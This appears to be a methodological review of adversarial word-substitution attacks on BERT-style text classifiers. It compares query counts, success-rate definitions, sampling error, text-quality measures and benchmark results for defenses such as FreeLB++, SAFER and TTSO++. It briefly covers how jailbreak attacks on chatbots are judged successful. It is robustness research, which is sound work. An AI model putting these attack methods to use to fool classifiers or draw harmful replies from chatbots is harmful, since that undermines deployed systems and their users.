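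These results don't transfer directly to word substitution. The edits in those experiments could turn a passage into gibberish, so the search space was practically unlimited and a larger budget kept finding more successful attacks. In a strict space, the success rate can level off early. For BERT on MR in Yoo and colleagues' embedding space, PSO averaged 2,413 queries per success but succeeded no more often than beam search, which averaged 175. Researchers can find this point by raising the budget for each model separately until the success rate stops rising, since attacks on a defended model may need many more queries to reach it. A single cap, like the one in the defense benchmark described later, can hide this difference.

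### Counting queries

Average query counts are hard to compare because researchers count differently. For TextFooler on MR, Morris and colleagues report 77 queries, Guo and colleagues 110, and Lv and colleagues 145. Morris and Lv both attacked BERT, so the victim model can't easily explain why Lv's figure is nearly twice Morris's. The gap could come from differences in counting or in constraints, since a strict filter leaves fewer substitutes to test.

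An average query count can include or exclude failed attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search succeeds on 3 of 10 texts after 100 queries each and fails on the other 7 after 1,000 queries each. It averages 100 queries per successful attack and 730 over all attacks, and it uses 7,300 / 3, or about 2,433, queries for each adversarial example it finds. Yoo and colleagues report the average over successful attacks only. This average makes a search look efficient if it succeeds only on easy texts, and it makes thorough searches such as PSO look worse because their averages include hard texts on which the other searches fail.

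Morris and colleagues' averages probably include failed attacks as well as successful ones. Their genetic algorithm averaged 4,432 queries for BERT on MR under strict constraints, while Yoo and colleagues' averaged 516 per success on the same dataset in a similarly strict space. Morris and colleagues' algorithm had a success rate of 12%, so most of its runs would have gone through all 20 generations and failed. Tamber and colleagues instead average the number of editing steps, counting every failure as the maximum of 512. This keeps failures in the average but makes it depend on the maximum the researchers chose.

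A search may reach "omit the films" by changing "skip" first or "film" first, and a program that stores the model's answers needs to run the model only once. An attacker who pays per query would store them, so counting only distinct texts is more realistic. Morris and colleagues appear to have counted repeats. Under TFAdjusted's constraints, the greedy search averaged 27 queries on reviews of about 20 words. Ranking the words and testing the original text use about 21 of these, which leaves around six for substitutes. Six swaps, each of a different word, can be combined into at most 63 altered texts. Unless a few reviews with far more options account for most of the genetic algorithm's 4,432 queries, it must have tested the same texts repeatedly, and most of the 164-fold difference in queries would disappear if the count left out repeats.

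The gradient ranking needs a separate line in the results. In Yoo and colleagues' table, it uses 55 queries per success on Yelp, against 187 for the unknown-token ranking. But calculating a gradient takes more computation than running the model once, and an attacker who sees only the model's outputs can't do it.

A usable report of query counts gives the average over successful attacks, the average over all attacks and the query cap. It also makes clear whether the counts include queries for word ranking, any random start and repeated texts.

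### Whether the constraints are too strict

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) question whether comparisons like Yoo and colleagues' can distinguish good searches from bad ones. They built an attack based on zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the direction of improvement from the model's outputs alone, and compared it with TextAttack's benchmark results. It did no better than existing searches under the benchmark's constraints, but the estimates helped slightly in the larger search spaces without constraints.

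Berger and colleagues also tried simple heuristics that choose substitutes from each word's nearest neighbors without querying the victim model. These had substantial success under the constraints and nearly full success without them, with about a tenth of the queries. They conclude that the benchmark's tasks are too easy and its constraints too strict for useful research on search methods.

Yoo and colleagues' figures support the complaint about strictness. Greedy search tests every permitted swap in the text in its first round. On SNLI in the embedding space, it succeeded after 7 queries on average, while the second sentence alone averages 8 words, so each word had less than one permitted substitute on average. On MR it took 35 queries for about 20 words, or fewer than two substitutes per word. With so few options, a sophisticated search and a simple one will mostly find the same texts,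 and random order was within 4 points of the unknown-token ranking on all three datasets.

The heuristics do less well on long texts. Lv and colleagues ran Berger and colleagues' random sampling against BERT on IMDB, where it lowered accuracy only from 90.9% to 62.8% and changed 10.7% of the words. BufferSearch lowered accuracy to 11.7% and changed 4.2%. The test was uneven because random sampling used 125 queries per review and BufferSearch used 502, though Lv and colleagues call the result a failure of the method. On a review of average length, TextFooler would still be ranking words by deletion after 125 queries and would not have tried any substitutes. A fair test would give both attacks the same query budget.

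Whether the constraints are "too strict" depends on the purpose of the experiment. The strict thresholds are meant to preserve meaning, and the texts that looser thresholds allow don't become valid just because the strict ones leave little to search. Simple heuristics almost always succeed without constraints, but this is weak evidence of anything except that changing enough words changes a classifier's output. Human raters would have to judge how many good substitutes the thresholds reject, because search performance doesn't measure that.

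A small search space helps when measuring robustness, because a researcher can test every text in it, but it is useless for comparing search methods. For that, it is better to keep the human-calibrated thresholds and use longer texts, where the number of combinations is large even if each word has only one or two substitutes. This already happens to some extent on Yelp, where PSO beat the unknown-token ranking by 14 points under the same thresholds that made the best searches indistinguishable on MR.

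## Computing success rates that can be compared

Two researchers can run the same search in the same space against the same model and still publish different success rates, because they divide by different numbers. The usual metrics all come from three counts: N, the number of texts in the test; C, the number the model classifies correctly before the attack; and F, the number of those C texts the attack turns into errors. As an invented example, suppose the model classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and the attack flips 720 of those 900.

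| Metric | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | C / N | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack | (C − F) / N | 18% |
| Success rate, correctly classified texts only | F / C | 80% |
| Success rate, all texts | F / N | 72% |
| Success rate, earlier errors counted as successes | (N − C + F) / N | 82% |
| Performance drop rate | (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy | 80% |

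All three success rows describe the same attack results. The rates differ because of the 100 texts that the model misclassified before the attack, and the gaps are wider for weaker models. If the model had classified only 600 texts correctly and the attack had flipped 480 of those, the three rates would be 80%, 48% and 88%.

Dividing by C works best for comparing attacks, because it excludes errors that the model made without the attack. For comparing models, accuracy under attack (some papers call it after-attack accuracy) matters more, because the success rate doesn't reflect the model's clean accuracy. For example, a model with 60% clean accuracy and a 20% attack success rate keeps 48% accuracy under attack, while a model with 90% clean accuracy and a 40% success rate keeps 54%, even though attacks on it succeed twice as often.

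Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, report the performance drop rate next to the success rate. When both accuracies come from the same texts, the drop rate equals F / C, so it adds nothing to a success rate with C as its denominator. If a paper gives different values for the two, they were probably computed on different texts or with different denominators.

### Definitions in use

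All three versions of the success rate appear in papers or follow from what papers report. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) runs TextFooler and divides the number of flipped texts by the size of the whole test set, which would give 72% in the example. *SoundBreak* (2026), which studies audio attacks on models that take in sound, images and text, leaves out inputs that the model got wrong before the attack, which would give 80%.

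The 82% version can follow from the definition of an adversarial example. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) require the altered text to stay similar to the original and the model's answer on it to differ from the true label. A text that the model already misclassifies meets both conditions with no changes. Jin and colleagues instead require the answer to differ from the model's answer on the original text, so an unchanged text no longer qualifies. But if the model wrongly calls a negative review positive, an attack that corrects the mistake would count as a success.

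Neither group seems to have computed its rates this way. Jin and colleagues describe the success rate as the number of wrong predictions divided by the total number of adversarial examples. That description is hard to interpret, but the calculation is clear from their results. On SNLI, TextFooler lowered one model's accuracy from 84.3% to 3.5%, and they report a success rate of 95.8%. This is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of texts the model classified correctly before the attack. Dividing by all texts would give 80.8%, and also counting the model's original errors as successes would give 96.5%.

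*PivotAttack* (2026) defines success as the "proportion of successfully misclassified examples" but gives no denominator. Some of the models it attacks are large language models, such as Qwen and Gemma, which may refuse to answer. The researchers dropped inputs that led to refusals, so models that refuse different inputs are evaluated on different examples. It is also unclear whether a refusal caused by the alteration should count as a success, since the model no longer gives the right label. Researchers who drop refusals should at least report how many there were for each model.

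Classifiers that assign several labels to one text need a different formula. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) scores each attack by the share of the model's original labels, correct or not, that disappear, then averages over all texts. If a model tags a film "comedy, romance, musical" and the attack changes this to "comedy, horror", two of the three original labels are gone and the score is 0.67. The false label "horror" doesn't affect the score, so an attack that only adds wrong labels scores zero. With one label per text, the measure becomes the share of all texts on which the model's answer changed, including any that changed from wrong to right.

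### Checking a published table

The three success rates each have a different arithmetic relation to the other columns of a results table:

- If success is F / C, then clean accuracy = accuracy under attack / (1 − success rate).
- If success is F / N, then clean accuracy = accuracy under attack + success rate.
- If earlier errors count as successes, then success rate = 100% − accuracy under attack.

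Li and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier for AG News with TextFooler and report a clean accuracy of 94.5%, an accuracy under attack of 19.1% and a success rate of 79.6%. They define the success rate as the number of texts successfully altered divided by "all texts attempted", which leaves open whether the attack attempted texts that the model already got wrong. If they had divided by all texts, the clean accuracy would have to be 98.7%, or the success rate 80.9% if texts the model already got wrong counted as successes. Dividing by the correctly classified texts implies a clean accuracy of 19.1 / 0.204 = 93.6%, close to the reported 94.5%, so they must have used that denominator.

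The remaining 0.9 points arise because Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and the other figures on 1,000 randomly chosen texts. A random sample of that size can easily be 0.9 points easier or harder than the full set. The mismatch hardly affects the success rate, which would have been 79.8% if they had started from 94.5%. But a reader who doesn't know about the two samples could waste time looking for a mistake.

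The first relation is less useful when success is close to 100%, because rounding then matters more. On IMDB, Li and colleagues report 5.3% accuracy under attack and 94.3% success for TextBugger. These rounded figures are compatible with any clean accuracy from 92.2% to 93.8%.

The same check does find a real error elsewhere in the paper. In an experiment on PGD-K, a defense that perturbs word vectors during training, one model's accuracy under TextFooler's attack is listed as 45.2% and the attack's success rate as 55.3%. These figures imply a clean accuracy of 101.1%, but the stated clean accuracy is 95.2%. With that clean accuracy, the success rate would be about 52.5% if the accuracy under attack is correct, and the accuracy under attack would be about 42.6% if the success rate is correct. It isn't possible to tell from this row alone which figure is wrong.

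Copying errors can pass this test, so it also helps to compare tables with each other. For the undefended BERT model under TextBugger, the main results show 23.5% accuracy and 75.0% success, but a later table shows 27.2% and 71.0%. The later pair matches the main table's result for BERT-Attack. It fits the formula, but it makes the undefended model look 3.7 points more robust and so understates how much the defenses in that table helped. Two defenses in the later table also have the same pair of values, 41.2% and 56.1%, which may be another error.

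A paper's text and tables can also give different accuracies. Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp from 95.6% to 6.8%, but their table lists 97.0% and 6.6%. Both pairs of figures give a success rate of about 93%.

### Sampling error

A success rate from 1,000 texts is an estimate of the rate on all texts of that kind. For a rate p measured on n attacked texts, the usual 95% interval extends this far on each side:

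1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a success rate of 85%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 7.0 points for 100 texts, 2.2 points for 1,000 and 0.4 points for 25,000. If success is F / C, then n is C, the number of texts the model classifies correctly before the attack, so a test on 1,000 texts with 90% clean accuracy has an n of 900.

The formula breaks down at 100%, where it gives an interval of zero width. A simple substitute is that if all n attacks succeed, the true rate is probably at least 1 − 3/n. In Morris and colleagues' rerun, for example, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on 100 IMDB reviews was 100%, up from 85.0% originally. If BERT classified about 90 of the reviews correctly, n is about 90 and the true rate is probably above 96%. If the true rate were 85%, the probability of 90 successes in a row would be less than one in a million. Chance therefore can't explain the 15-point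 gap, which must come from the model or the settings.

Comparing two attacks on separate samples is harder than estimating one rate, because both rates are uncertain. If each attack succeeds on about 85% of 1,000 texts, the interval for the difference is about 3.1 points on each side. Running both attacks on the same texts is much more precise, because only the texts on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 1,000 shared texts, attack A succeeds on 40 where B fails, and B succeeds on 15 where A fails. A's success rate is then 2.5 points higher, with an interval of about 1.4 points on each side, so A is probably better. With two separate samples, the same difference would be inconclusive.

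Chance does not easily explain some of the variation within one group's results. Morris and colleagues reran TextFooler against BERT on MR twice and got success rates of 91.1% and 88.7%. (They also list 86.6%, which is probably Jin and colleagues' figure.) The standard MR test set has only 1,066 texts, so any two samples of 1,000 from it share at least 934. If both reruns used that test set, the random choice of texts would change the rate by less than a point, and the 2.4-point gap must have another cause, such as a different trained model or a changed setting.

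Wang and Lin argue for attacking the whole test set, because a small subset may give an incomplete picture. On the datasets they use, this takes little compute but doesn't narrow the confidence interval much. MR has 1,066 test texts and SST-2 has 1,821, and even on SST-2 the interval at 85% success extends 1.6 points on each side. The main benefit is that everyone attacks the same texts. Attacking all 25,000 of IMDB's test reviews would shrink the interval a lot, but Jin and colleagues' attack on BERT averaged 1,134 queries per review, so the full set would need about 28 million queries.

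Narrow intervals also don't make two rates comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, about attacks that try to get harmful answers from chatbots. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. With enough patients the difference would be statistically significant, but it would not show that the new treatment is better. They argue that success rates should be compared only if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and each rate validly measures its quantity. A 72% success rate over all texts and an 80% rate over correctly classified texts fail the first condition, however many texts the researchers attack.

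### The share of words changed

The perturbation rate measures how much of a text the attack altered. Li and colleagues define it as

ρ = (number of positions where the word differs) / (number of words in the original)

This works for substitution but not for attacks that insert words, such as some modes of BAE. If an attack changes "dull, lifeless film" to "dull, utterly lifeless film", every word after the insertion shifts by one position. The formula then counts two of the three positions as changed, although the attack only added one word.

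The average also depends on which texts it includes. Suppose an attack succeeds on 8 of 10 texts, changing 15% of the words in each, and fails on the other 2 after changing 30%. The average is 15% over the successes alone, 18% if the failures count as 30%, and 12% if they count as 0%. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) scores word overlap and fluency only on successful examples, because an attack could otherwise improve its scores by leaving texts unchanged.

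Like query counts, quality scores averaged over successes favor attacks that succeed only on easy texts. Guo and colleagues therefore leave an attack out of their quality comparison if its success rate is more than 20% below the others'. Comparing only texts on which every attack succeeded, as Yoo and colleagues did, is stricter but gives little information about difficult texts.

### Success that also requires quality

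An attack can raise its success rate by producing worse texts, so several researchers have tried to measure success rate and text quality together. In Xu and colleagues' framework, the text should fool the classifier, resemble the original, read fluently and keep its original label.

They compared the quality of texts from six attacks at roughly equal strength, tuning each attack until the classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell to about 90%, 80% or 70%. They measured similarity with BLEU and USE. For fluency, they used the language model XLNet to compare the probability of the altered text with that of the original, adjusted for length. They had first tried a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English, but it labeled plainly incoherent texts as acceptable.

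Attacks that lower a model's accuracy by about the same amount can still differ in how closely their texts match the originals. On short Yelp reviews, two attacks lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 96.8% to about 93%. The texts from HotFlip, which swaps whole words, had an average BLEU score of 92.6. The texts from FGM, which adds noise to the word vectors and then looks up the nearest real words, scored 34.6.

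The matching is only approximate. At the 80% level, the same classifier had 88.7% accuracy under FGM and 83.9% under a close variant of it. Xu and colleagues also leave the fourth criterion to human judges, so their automatic scores don't measure whether an attack kept the label.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, combine damage and similarity into one number. They study translation, where no label flips and the output simply gets better or worse. Let s_src be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let a be the similarity between the model's original translation and a human reference translation, and b the same for the translation of the altered sentence. Then

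d = (a − b) / a, or 0 if the translation did not get worse

success = s_src + d

A value above 1 means the translation lost more meaning than the source sentence did. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, so d is 0.5. If the altered source sentence has a similarity of 0.8 to the original, the score is 1.3 and the attack has exposed a weakness in the model. If the similarity is only 0.4, the score is 0.9, and the translation may have changed mostly because the source sentence did.

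Michel and colleagues tested three ways of replacing words in French sentences before translating the sentences into English. The table gives their results for a word-based LSTM, with the two parts added together. They measured similarity with chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters.

| Permitted replacement | Source similarity | Relative loss in translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
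| One of the 10 nearest words | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with characters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

Unrestricted replacement damages the translation most, but it also changes the source most. Only character swaps score above 1. The measure may favor these swaps, since a misspelled word keeps most of its characters while a perfect synonym may share none with the original. Michel and colleagues found that chrF agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did, but they tested it on these three kinds of change, not on synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings.

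The framework also covers classification, where d is 1 if the label flipped and 0 otherwise. Every successful attack therefore scores above 1 unless the similarity between the two texts is 0, so classification needs a different threshold. Requiring a total of at least 1.9 is the same as requiring a flipped label and a similarity of at least 0.9, which brings back the problem of choosing a similarity threshold.

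A more direct approach is to count invalid examples as failures, as Zhou and colleagues did. Guo and colleagues have the language model GPT-4o label the altered texts and report the consistency rate, which is how often its label matches the true one. Multiplying this rate by the success rate gives the share of attacked texts with a valid adversarial example. In the example at the start, if 540 of the 720 flipped texts keep their true label, the consistency rate is 75% and the adjusted success rate is 540 / 900 = 60%. Accuracy under attack rises from 18% to 36%. The adjusted success rate is a lower bound on the model's weakness, since the attack may have missed valid examples.

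When an attack has to meet more than one requirement, each text must be checked against all of them, because separate averages don't show how many texts meet them all. If 75% of the texts that flip the model's prediction keep their meaning and 75% are fluent, anywhere from 50% to 75% could meet both requirements.

### What counts as a success

When researchers attack a classifier, a program can check whether the label changed. Chatbot replies have no label to check, so researchers need another way to decide whether the model complied. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys attacks that use diffusion models, which turn random noise into images or text step by step. It finds that researchers define success in three ways. Some look for keywords, such as the phrases of a refusal, some use a trained classifier, and some ask a language model to judge the reply.

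The choice of how to judge success changes the result by more than most of the differences discussed so far. One attack in the survey has a success rate of 90% on the chatbot Llama-3-8B when success is judged by how the reply begins, and 74% when a GPT model is the judge. On three other models, the gaps are 14, 14 and 17 percentage points. The attack is the same in every case, so neither the search nor its settings can explain the gaps.

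Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't convert the published rates to a common definition, because that would have meant rerunning every attack. They report each rate under its original definition and draw conclusions across papers only where a pattern holds under more than one definition. Rates differ so much between definitions that an attack that succeeds 85% of the time by the opening-words check may be no better than one that succeeds 70% of the time according to a judge.

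## Rerunning published defenses under one attack setting

A defense changes a classifier or its training to make it harder to fool. Researchers usually test their own defense by attacking the defended model and reporting its remaining accuracy. They also choose the attack, and a mild one can make a weak defense look good. Li and colleagues found that earlier defense papers differed in where the attacker got synonyms, what share of words it could change and how many queries it could make. Most defenses had also been tested against only a few attacks.

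Some defenses had a further advantage because they used the attacker's own list of synonyms. All but one of the certified defenses, which mathematically guarantee that no permitted substitution will change the model's answer, relied on this. To compare the methods fairly, Li and colleagues reran ten published defenses and one of their own on BERT, with the same limits on every attacker.

### Four limits on the attacker

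- **Sentence similarity:** the altered text must score at least 0.84 on USE. They took this value from TextAttack's version of TextFooler.
- **Synonyms:** the attacker can try at most 50 per word. They ran five greedy attacks with between 10 and 70 synonyms, and BERT's accuracy hardly fell any further beyond 50.
- **Words changed:** the attacker can change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB. They chose these in the same way, after testing 10% to 50% on AG News and 2% to 14% on IMDB. The average text has 44 words on AG News and 208 on IMDB, so the limits allow about 13 and 20 changed words.
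- **Queries:** the attacker can make at most 50 queries per word of the text.

They then kept the three attacks that did the most damage: TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack.

The query limit is 50 × 44 = 2,200 queries for an average AG News text and 50 × 208 = 10,400 for an average IMDB review. TextFooler averaged 317 and 488 queries on undefended BERT, or 14% and 5% of the limit. It would rarely reach the limit even if it tested 50 synonyms for every word it doesn't skip. On a 44-word text, it needs 45 queries to score the original and rank the words, which leaves enough to test 50 synonyms for each of 43 words. Most texts of that length contain more than one stop word, which the attack skips.

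Li and colleagues tried the genetic algorithm and PSO but left them out because they were slow and did poorly within the query limit. They argue that allowing a huge number of queries would be unfair to defenses, since almost no model stays accurate against such an attacker. But the benchmark then measures resistance to greedy search, and a defense that does well in it could still fail against a more thorough search.

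The similarity limit of 0.84 can be read in two ways. Li and colleagues describe the score as a cosine, which would allow an angle of up to 32.9 degrees between the two texts' vectors. But 0.84 is also TextFooler's angular similarity threshold, rounded, and on that scale it allows only 28.8 degrees. The angular reading is more likely because they built the benchmark on TextAttack, which uses the angular scale by default. Anyone reusing the limit should check the metric in TextDefender, the code library Li and colleagues released.

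They also define the score as a comparison with the original text, whereas TextFooler's recipe compares with the current text. Their results fit the recipe better, because TextFooler's success rate on AG News was 79.6%, far above the 25.0% that Hauser and colleagues measured when comparing with the original text.

The source of synonyms is unclear too. Li and colleagues write that the attacks used synonyms from GloVe, a set of ordinary word embeddings, in the experiments for choosing the limit of 50, but from counter-fitted embeddings in the main experiments. If both statements are right, they tuned the limit on a different attack from the one in the main experiments.

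None of the four limits is based on human judgments of meaning. Readers were on average unsure whether TextFooler's texts kept their meaning, so some of the errors in the benchmark are probably on texts whose meaning had changed. This may also distort the ranking of defenses, because a defense that teaches a model to treat true synonyms alike would get no credit for that when the attacker swaps in a word with a different meaning.

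### Results for eleven defenses

The defenses fall into a few families:

- Adversarial data augmentation (ADA) adds altered texts to the training data, and MixADA also trains on blends of examples.
- PGD-K, FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT disturb the word vectors during training, in the direction that increases the model's error.
- DNE and ASCC train on mixtures of a word's vector with those of its synonyms.
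- SAFER and RanMASK run the model on many random variants of each text and combine the outputs. SAFER makes the variants with synonyms and RanMASK by hiding words.

The table shows accuracy in percent, before the attack ("clean") and under TextFooler (TF), TextBugger (TB) and BERT-Attack (BA).

| Defense | AG News, clean | TF | TB | BA | IMDB, clean | TF | TB | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
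| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| ADA | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD-K | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
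| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' variant of FreeLB, a 2020 method. FreeLB keeps its perturbation of the word vectors within a small fixed size. FreeLB++ drops this restriction and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Each step has a fixed length α, so t steps can still move a vector by at most tα.

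Under TextFooler on AG News, FreeLB++ keeps 51.5% accuracy, compared with 38.6% for the best published defense and 19.1% for plain BERT. It also ties for the highest clean accuracy. Under BERT-Attack on the same dataset, though, it keeps 41.8%, and six of the ten published defenses do better, including the original FreeLB.

The ranking also changes between datasets. Under TextFooler, ADA comes second on AG News but ties for last among the defenses on IMDB. It has an advantage over the other defenses because its user has to know which attack to expect to generate the training examples.

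Tuning explains part of FreeLB++'s lead. Li and colleagues ran each published defense with the settings from its original paper, but chose 30 steps for FreeLB++ because its accuracy under attack peaked there. When they loosened the size restriction on PGD-K, a 2018 method, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 24.8% to 43.6%, higher than that of any published defense in the table. Under BERT-Attack, the loosened PGD-K reached 45.1% and beat FreeLB++. Other defenses might also have improved with tuning.

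On IMDB, FreeLB++ is ahead of every other defense under all three attacks. Li and colleagues call the margin large, but it leads SAFER by only 5.8, 2.9 and 1.4 points. They write that they attacked 1,000 texts per dataset, but the IMDB results for SAFER, DNE and RanMASK suggest a smaller sample. All nine accuracies are multiples of 0.5, as they would be with 200 texts. With 1,000 texts, the probability of this happening by chance is about one in two million.

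These three defenses take a lot of computation to attack, which would explain a smaller sample. Each prediction combines the model's outputs for 100 random variants of the text on AG News and 16 on IMDB, so attacking SAFER on one AG News text takes roughly 35,000 model runs. If the sample was 200 reviews, SAFER's 39.5% under TextFooler has a margin of error of about ±7 points, and chance alone could explain its gap to FreeLB++.

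Li and colleagues averaged the variants' outputs instead of combining them by voting, because voting hides the probability changes that score-based attacks rely on. This choice affects measured robustness.

### When the defender knows the attacker's synonyms

In the main experiments, the attackers used synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings and the defenders used synonyms from GloVe. Li and colleagues then gave three defenses the attackers' synonyms and repeated the AG News attacks.

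| Defense | Synonyms | Clean accuracy (%) | Under TextFooler (%) | Under TextBugger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Its own | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 |
| SAFER | The attacker's | 93.8 | 46.6 | 55.4 |
| DNE | Its own | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 |
| DNE | The attacker's | 93.4 | 44.9 | 42.2 |
| ASCC | Its own | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 |
| ASCC | The attacker's | 91.4 | 39.0 | 44.2 |

Defenses that know the attacker's synonyms gain 11 to 16 points under TextFooler and 7 to 14 under TextBugger. Under TextFooler, SAFER would have ranked well ahead of RanMASK in a paper where attack and defense shared a synonym list, but behind it in a paper that kept the lists separate.

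Even with separate lists, the defenders could anticipate some of the attackers' substitutes. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appear in the attackers' list, which includes 73% of the defenders' synonyms for those words. A defender facing wholly unfamiliar substitutes might do worse than in the "its own" rows.

Li and colleagues argue that a defender in practice can't control which synonyms an attacker uses, and they recommend that future papers report results for defenses without access to the attacker's synonym list. This is the right default for anyone choosing a defense to deploy. Results with a shared list are still useful for checking a certified defense, since its guarantee applies only to the substitutions it covers, as long as the paper clearly labels those results.

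### Adversarial training and the random seed

Training on adversarial examples is the oldest and simplest of these defenses, and researchers disagree about whether it works. Jin and colleagues reported that training on TextFooler's output made models more robust, but Alzantot and colleagues had earlier found no effect with GeneticAttack.

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on MR with BERT. They attacked the 9,595 training reviews, which produced 7,382 adversarial examples with TextFooler and 825 with TFAdjusted, the version with thresholds set by human judgment. They then trained BERT on the original data alone, with the TextFooler examples added, and with the TFAdjusted examples added. Each version was trained for ten passes through the data with each of five random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They ran both attacks on each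 of the 15 resulting models, using 1,000 test reviews.

The three groups of models were about equally robust on average across seeds. Training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, and training on TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Robustness varied considerably between seeds, and even between passes through the data in the same training run. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model on each version of the data and happened to get a more robust one from the enlarged set. This is a guess, but the variation Morris and colleagues measured makes it plausible.

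The test is weak for TFAdjusted, because its 825 examples add less than 9% to the training data. It gives stronger evidence about TextFooler's examples, which enlarged the data by 77% and made no clear difference.

ADA, in the defense benchmark, uses the same basic idea, and it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 19.1% to 38.6%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because AG News has 120,000 training texts, so an attack can produce many more examples to learn from than it can on MR. But Li and colleagues report a single figure for each defense and don't show how much it would change with another seed. Until someone repeats the benchmark with several seeds, gaps of a few points between defenses are weak evidence of a real difference, and even ADA's much larger gain needs repeating.

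The computation needed to generate examples has also limited the evidence. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) point out that recent attacks need a large search and a computationally heavy sentence encoder for every text, which makes it hard to generate new examples throughout training.

### A wider benchmark with default attacks

Wang and Lin set out to extend the 2021 benchmark, which they considered too narrow because it covered two classification datasets and only defenses from before 2021. They used six datasets. SST-2 and MR were joined by MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, SciTail, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and SIQA and CSQA, which contain multiple-choice questions that need common sense. They used BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa (a later model of the same type) and BGE-M3, an embedding model with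 567 million parameters.

They limited the benchmark to defenses that need no synonym list and work with any model. This avoids the problem of shared synonyms, but it also excludes SAFER, DNE and ASCC. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT appear in both benchmarks. (PGD-K and TA-VAT are the earlier benchmark's names for two of them.) The others change the training target or the loss:

- Standard and adversarial label smoothing (SLS and ALS) train the model to be less than fully certain of each label.
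- Flooding-X stops the training error from falling below a set level.
- TTSO trains with a high temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities, and TTSO++ is Wang and Lin's own variant of it.

The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, in percent.

| Defense | SST-2, BERT | MR, BERT | MRPC, BERT | SciTail, BERT | MR, RoBERTa | MR, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.59 | 3.94 | 2.32 | 44.45 | 6.75 | 9.94 |
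| PGD | 8.73 | 12.85 | 9.86 | 50.19 | 6.29 | 5.35 |
| FreeLB | 8.57 | 6.66 | 11.48 | 47.04 | 5.53 | 8.63 |
| TAVAT | 10.71 | 8.26 | 8.70 | 52.21 | 6.19 | 10.60 |
| Flooding-X | 11.64 | 5.44 | 7.48 | 49.62 | 7.79 | 6.66 |
| SLS | 12.25 | 13.60 | 6.32 | 48.02 | 20.83 | 17.45 |
| ALS | 15.54 | 11.07 | 5.97 | 50.80 | 17.07 | 17.92 |
| TTSO | 41.63 | 35.27 | 41.62 | 52.02 | 42.40 | 47.84 |
| TTSO++ | 43.27 | 38.09 | 42.49 | 54.47 | 43.39 | 49.44 |

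TTSO++ has the highest accuracy under attack for every model and dataset, with both TextFooler and TextBugger. Most of the gain comes from the existing TTSO, and TTSO++ usually adds only a point or two. A separate test is needed to tell whether temperature training makes a model harder to fool or only makes its probabilities less useful to the attack.

The lead is much smaller on the commonsense questions, which Wang and Lin tested only with RoBERTa and TextFooler. On SIQA, accuracy under attack is 58.0% without a defense, 62.3% with TAVAT and 63.0% with TTSO++. Plain TTSO reaches 59.2%, which is lower than either kind of label smoothing. The attack averaged only about 16 queries per question on SIQA, so these results are weak evidence of how the defenses would perform against a stronger attack.

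The benefits of PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT depend on the model. All three improve BERT on MR but none improves RoBERTa there, and PGD roughly halves DeBERTa's accuracy under attack. All three methods also make training slow. Training RoBERTa with PGD took 4 to 10 times as long as training it without a defense, while methods that change only the loss or the training target took at most 1.3 times as long.

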